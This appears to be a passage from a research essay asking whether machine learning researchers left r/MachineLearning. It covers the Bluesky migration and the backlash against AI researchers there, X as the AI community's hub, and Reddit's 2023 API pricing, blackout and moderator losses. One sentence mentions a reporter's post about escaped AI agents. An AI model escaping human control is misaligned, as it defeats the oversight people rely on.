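Other measurements are no more specific to machine learning. Times Higher Education's *X's Altmetric hegemony 'ending', with Bluesky 'clear alternative'* (2025) reports on a study of nearly 15,000 publications that found discussion spread across both platforms. Those publications came from multidisciplinary and library science journals, whereas machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. In neuroscience, a neighbouring field, The Transmitter's *'Huge influx' of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky* reports that daily posts during one week in late 2024 were more than 400% above the October average.

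AI researchers who joined Bluesky that autumn met more hostility. On 26 November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released a collection of one million public Bluesky posts for machine learning research. Users accused the employee of theft, and some sent death threats. The employee removed the data within 12 hours and, as 404 Media reported, apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent".

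The anger spread to people who had nothing to do with the dataset. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan describes lists that let users block AI researchers in bulk, one of which included Yan. One person Yan quotes had hoped Bluesky would be "the next data twitter" but now planned to take a break from it. Yan decided to stay on both platforms. These are the experiences of a small, annoyed group soon after a dispute, and Yan notes that several AI researchers kept patiently explaining their work on Bluesky.

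The hostility persisted into the summer of 2026. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic reports being surprised by how much abuse followed a Bluesky post about escaped AI agents. That post was about safety and came from a reporter, so the response is weak evidence of how users would treat someone presenting a new training method. Still, a researcher would have reason to hesitate before announcing one there.

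Most of the visible discussion among AI researchers seems to have stayed on X. *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (Fischer and Mills, 2026) describes papers, model releases, job moves and technical arguments spreading there in real time. It adds that researchers were an influential part of Twitter long before Musk bought it. The article gives examples, which favour famous people and large companies, but no count of researchers.

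Yang (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Researchers Are Finding Their Voice on X* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quieter online, while researchers at Chinese laboratories have joined X in large numbers to explain their work and recruit. If so, some of the researchers missing from Reddit may have stopped posting publicly altogether rather than moved to another platform. Many researchers also keep X accounts for visibility but no longer post, according to the academic publisher De Gruyter (2025).

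### How little evidence there is about leaving Reddit

All these migration studies start with people who were on Twitter. Those who left for Bluesky moved between two similar feeds of short posts by named people, often because of politics or Twitter's new owner. Leaving r/MachineLearning for Twitter means giving up long threads and pseudonyms, and most people who did so would have had to move before Musk bought the company, since ML Twitter was already well established by then. The Bluesky figures therefore cannot be used as a count of researchers who left Reddit.

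No published study appears to have made that count. Quelle and colleagues' method depends on recognising the same person on two platforms, which is much harder when one of the accounts uses a pseudonym. Cost is another obstacle. *GitScholar* notes that the major social media platforms do not make their data freely available.

There is also some evidence of movement toward Reddit. *How scientists are making the most of Reddit* (Docter-Loeb, 2024) reports that some scientists who were cutting back on Twitter had found a community on Reddit. The article covers science in general and does not indicate that machine learning researchers were among them. It does show that Twitter's appeal was not permanent, and that a researcher unhappy there could see an old-fashioned forum as an improvement.

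Researchers seem to have used both Twitter and Reddit for years. The AlphaStar team chose r/MachineLearning for its 2019 AMA, and the quarrel of 2020 spread across both platforms. Someone could test whether Twitter later replaced Reddit by sampling conference papers from each year since 2014 and recording where their authors answered questions about them. Authors who join a thread about their own paper often identify themselves, so pseudonyms would be less of a problem than in a study of ordinary members.

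## The view that Reddit's 2023 API changes damaged the forum

Other users blame Reddit. In 2023 the company began charging for heavy use of its API (application programming interface), which outside software uses to read from and write to the site. Moderators closed thousands of subreddits in protest, and Reddit replaced some of those moderators. These users argue that r/MachineLearning lost tools and people it needed to keep weak posts out, and that researchers left as the quality fell. This explanation is easier to test than gradual growth or the appeal of Twitter because the API changes have a known date, and researchers who had already left by the spring of 2023 must have had some other reason.

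### The price and the reasons for it

For years, developers had used Reddit's API for free to build phone apps for reading the site and bots that helped moderators. AI companies had also used the API for free, to collect text for training language models. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, objected to the AI companies' free use, saying in an April 2023 interview quoted in Axios' *Thousands of Reddit communities go dark in protest of API changes* that Reddit did not need to give away the value of its data to "some of the largest companies in the world for free".

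The new price also applied to the phone apps. Grantham-Philips (2023), in *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums*, gives it as 24 cents per 1,000 calls from 1 July. A call is a single request from a program, for example to load a thread. Christian Selig, who developed the iPhone app Apollo, estimated that it would cost about $20 million a year, though Huffman disputed this. At the published price, Selig's estimate implies about 7 billion calls a month:

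7,000,000,000 × $0.24 / 1,000 = $1.68 million a month

*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo had about 900,000 daily users, according to its developer, Selig. Each user would have cost him about $22 a year in API fees.

Huffman put the infrastructure cost of supporting third-party apps at about $10 million a year, half of what Apollo alone would have paid. But the apps also didn't show Reddit's advertisements. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that Reddit earned $12.31 a year in advertising from each daily user, or about $11 million for Apollo's users. The other apps they studied had roughly as many users between them as Apollo, so Apollo's share of the infrastructure cost might have been $5 million, for a total of $16 million. The price was steep, but closer to Reddit's likely losses than it appears from the infrastructure cost alone. The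 short notice may have done as much harm. Developers had 30 days to adapt, according to MacRumors' *Reddit Threatens to Remove Moderators From Subreddits Continuing Apollo-Related Blackouts* (2023).

Huffman's argument about AI companies proved commercially sound, since Reddit later sold them access in deals worth more than $200 million over three years. It is a weaker argument for charging Apollo, an app for reading and posting on Reddit.

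### The blackout and r/MachineLearning's part in it

Selig had worked out the cost by the end of May, and users then began planning a protest, according to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*. On 12 June, moderators began making their subreddits private, which hid them from non-members, or restricting them. Morris (2023), in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, counted nearly 7,200 closed subreddits by mid-morning in New York, with only 15 of the 88 largest still visible. The number reached nearly 9,000 that week, out of more than 100,000 active subreddits. The protest was originally planned to last 48 hours, but over 4,000 subreddits were still taking part on the Friday. Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* includes one estimate that traffic fell by 6.6%.

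Reddit kept its API price. Huffman called the moderators a "landed gentry", and the company warned that it would find new moderators for large forums that stayed private. Apollo closed on 30 June. In July Reddit removed the moderators of r/malefashionadvice, which had more than 5.4 million subscribers, and advertised for volunteers to run it, according to Engadget's *Reddit takes control of popular subreddit that protested API changes* (2023).

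r/MachineLearning almost certainly closed too. The best evidence from the time is in *r/Haskell is going dark*, a thread on a forum for users of the programming language Haskell. One programmer listed the closed subreddits among those they visited, and r/MachineLearning was there along with r/math and r/linux. People writing later in the thread mention that the planned 48 hours had passed, so the programmer probably wrote during the first days of the blackout. AI Expert Network, the consultancy, also mentions the forum's participation. It is unclear how long the forum stayed closed or whether it continued to protest in some other way. No account outside Reddit seems to give its moderators' reasons.

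The consultancy is also the only outside source for a more serious loss, the resignation of the forum's most active moderator. It reports that the moderator announced in mid-2023 that they were stepping down because of the API pricing, but it doesn't name them or quote the announcement. Although the account fits what happened elsewhere on Reddit, it needs better confirmation.

One weakness of a subreddit as a research venue is that its moderators can block access to past discussions, even if only briefly. Korzekwa had cited the AlphaStar team's AMA for details of the program's training, and readers who weren't members could not have checked that citation while the forum was private. In the Haskell thread, a user complained of losing access to their own comments. Academic journals also have disputes with their publishers, but their editors usually can't block access to back issues.

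### How weaker moderation could drive researchers away

r/MachineLearning relies on its moderators to remove popular posts that don't belong there. If they lose their tools, they work more slowly or give up. More weak posts then stay on the front page, and specialists lose patience. The timing would have been especially bad, because moderators across Reddit were just beginning to deal with machine-written posts.

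Some moderators relied on the apps. One from r/litecoin told Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, that they moderated through Apollo partly because it could detect new accounts. But according to Grantham-Philips, Reddit said that 93% of moderators' actions already went through its own apps or a desktop computer. If so, the closures directly affected at most 7% of actions, though these may have included urgent ones by moderators away from their desks.

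Reddit also promised free API access for moderation tools. *r/Haskell is going dark* quotes a statement that names several, including anti-spam bots, and lists improvements to Reddit's own mobile app. Two of these, a better queue of posts awaiting review and a built-in inbox for moderators' mail, weren't due until September, so anyone who moderated by phone faced at least two months without them. The effect on routine work at r/MachineLearning was probably small, because AutoModerator, the program that applies a subreddit's automatic rules, is part of Reddit itself. AutoModerator handles tasks such as checking titles for tags, although it can't judge the papers being posted.

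Losing volunteers' goodwill may have mattered more than losing tools. BotDefense, a volunteer service that helped subreddits ban spam accounts, shut down despite the exemption. Quartz reported that the moderators of r/IAmA, Reddit's main forum for question sessions, had stopped organising them. A forum can look much the same from outside after such a decision. There is no evidence that r/MachineLearning's moderators stopped inviting researchers or arranging sessions, but if they did, this could have harmed it as a research venue more than a few extra bad posts a day.

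One moderator's impact depends on how the work was shared. AI Expert Network reports dozens of new posts a day, and the moderator who left may have been the one it credits with hundreds of actions a month. If the forum received 30 posts a day, or 900 a month, and this moderator took 300 actions a month, they could have handled up to a third of all posts. The share would be lower if many of those actions concerned comments.

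The consultancy also says that the remaining moderators kept enforcing the rules strictly, which counts against the idea that filtering collapsed. A technical forum may find replacements for moderators who leave. When someone in the Haskell thread said that nobody had volunteered to moderate r/haskell, at least two people offered. New moderators still need time to learn what experienced ones know, and moderating r/MachineLearning is a far bigger job than moderating r/haskell.

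### Activity after the apps closed

Waltenberger and colleagues conducted the most direct study of how the changes affected Reddit. Reddit doesn't disclose which app a comment came from, so they selected 9,125 people who had posted in the subreddits devoted to six of the apps. They compared activity from February to May 2023 with activity from August to November.

The average number of these people active each day fell 22%, from 3,263 to 2,548. Their comments fell by only 16%, so the people who left had probably commented less than those who stayed. The closure of the apps clearly had an effect, because 331 people made their last comment on 30 June, compared with about six on an ordinary day. But the policy may not account for the whole 22%. Even at the ordinary rate of six departures a day, about 1,100 of the 9,125 would have stopped commenting between the middle of the first period and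 the middle of the second, and newcomers would have replaced only some of them.

Activity barely changed in the ten large subreddits most popular with app users. On average, about 127,200 people a day commented there before the protest and 126,700 after it. r/MachineLearning was not one of the ten. Four of the ten were about sport, where activity follows the season, so the start of the American football season could have hidden losses elsewhere. Still, a general exodus from Reddit should have shown up in these figures.

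If r/MachineLearning lost researchers, these results suggest that most of them did not leave because the apps closed. Even if every researcher there had used one of the apps, a 22% fall would have left nearly four in five. Researchers could have been quicker to leave than other app users, since many already had an audience on Twitter. Daily activity fell by 45% among people who had publicly threatened to quit Reddit, but they made up fewer than one in forty of the app users active on a typical day before the protest.

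The study provides much less evidence on the argument from moderation, because its data end in November 2023 and a forum whose standards slip may lose its specialists over several years. It also counts people and comments but does not measure their quality. The nearest thing to evidence of a later decline on r/MachineLearning is AI Expert Network's remark that some longtime users noticed fewer upvotes per post after the changes. AI Expert Network gives no figures, and fewer upvotes could result from weaker posts, fewer voters or a change in how Reddit displays posts.

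Researchers who wanted another forum like Reddit had few good options. Lemmy, a network of independently run forums with a similar design, grew from about 1,400 active users in June 2023 to nearly 69,000 in July, then fell to around 32,000. That was far fewer than r/MachineLearning's more than two million members, though a few hundred of the right people would have been enough for a research forum.

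### Trends that began before 2023

A fall in activity after June 2023 would not by itself show that the API changes caused it. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) gives a comparable example from what it calls curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. After ChatGPT's release, these forums lost about 18% of their posts a year relative to others of similar size, but they had been losing posts at almost exactly the same rate for at least five years before it.

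In a forum that shrinks by 18% a year, the twelve months after the June 2023 blackout will look much worse than the twelve months before, even if Reddit's policy made no difference. To test whether the policy did damage, researchers would need to find out whether the decline sped up, or whether forums that lost moderators did worse than similar ones that kept them. The study gives no figure for r/MachineLearning, and nobody seems to have tested it this way.

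The forum's known earlier history also points to older causes. Its best-known sessions with researchers took place before 2020, and Gwern's complaint about uninformed discussion, which didn't name the forum, dates from 2021. AI Expert Network describes one user's complaint that beginner-friendly posts were gaining upvotes in a forum of 2.6 million subscribers. That complaint was about the forum's users rather than the API, and it could date from before or after the blackout, since at its average rate of growth the forum would have reached that size around the middle of 2023.

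The API changes could still have worsened an existing loss of specialists. A forum that is already losing specialists has fewer people to replace a moderator who resigns, and the resignation may prompt others to leave.

### Why the effect is hard to study

The changes also made it harder to find out what happened. Reddit said that researchers would not have to pay, according to Axios. But Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Minnesota's *Expert Alert*, argued that the fees would harm researchers, students and people who make tools for moderators. *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024) collects posts that moderators had pinned to the top of 5,351 subreddits on 11 and 12 June. Its creator, who used the API to gather them, also warns that researchers can no longer do this kind of work without outside funding.

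That may be too pessimistic for a project of this size. Reddit allows registered software 100 free requests a minute, so even three requests per subreddit would take less than three hours. Collecting years of comments from many forums is a much larger task. Waltenberger and colleagues relied on Arctic Shift, an archive created by one person, Arthur Heitmann, so such research depends on volunteers much as the forums do.

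Data from the blackout also have gaps. In *The Reddit Blackout*, Rajamani found no posts from r/SocialAnxiety for the days it took part. It wasn't clear whether users had deleted them or the download tool could not reach posts from a private forum. Forums that stayed open are also an imperfect comparison. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes an experiment that was running on r/climateskeptics during the blackout. That forum stayed open, but the researchers warned that disruption elsewhere on Reddit might have affected its traffic and discussions.

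The collection of pinned posts takes its list of subreddits from the protest organisers' lists of participants. If r/MachineLearning was among them and its moderators had pinned an announcement, the collection should contain their reasons for closing and how long they planned to stay closed.
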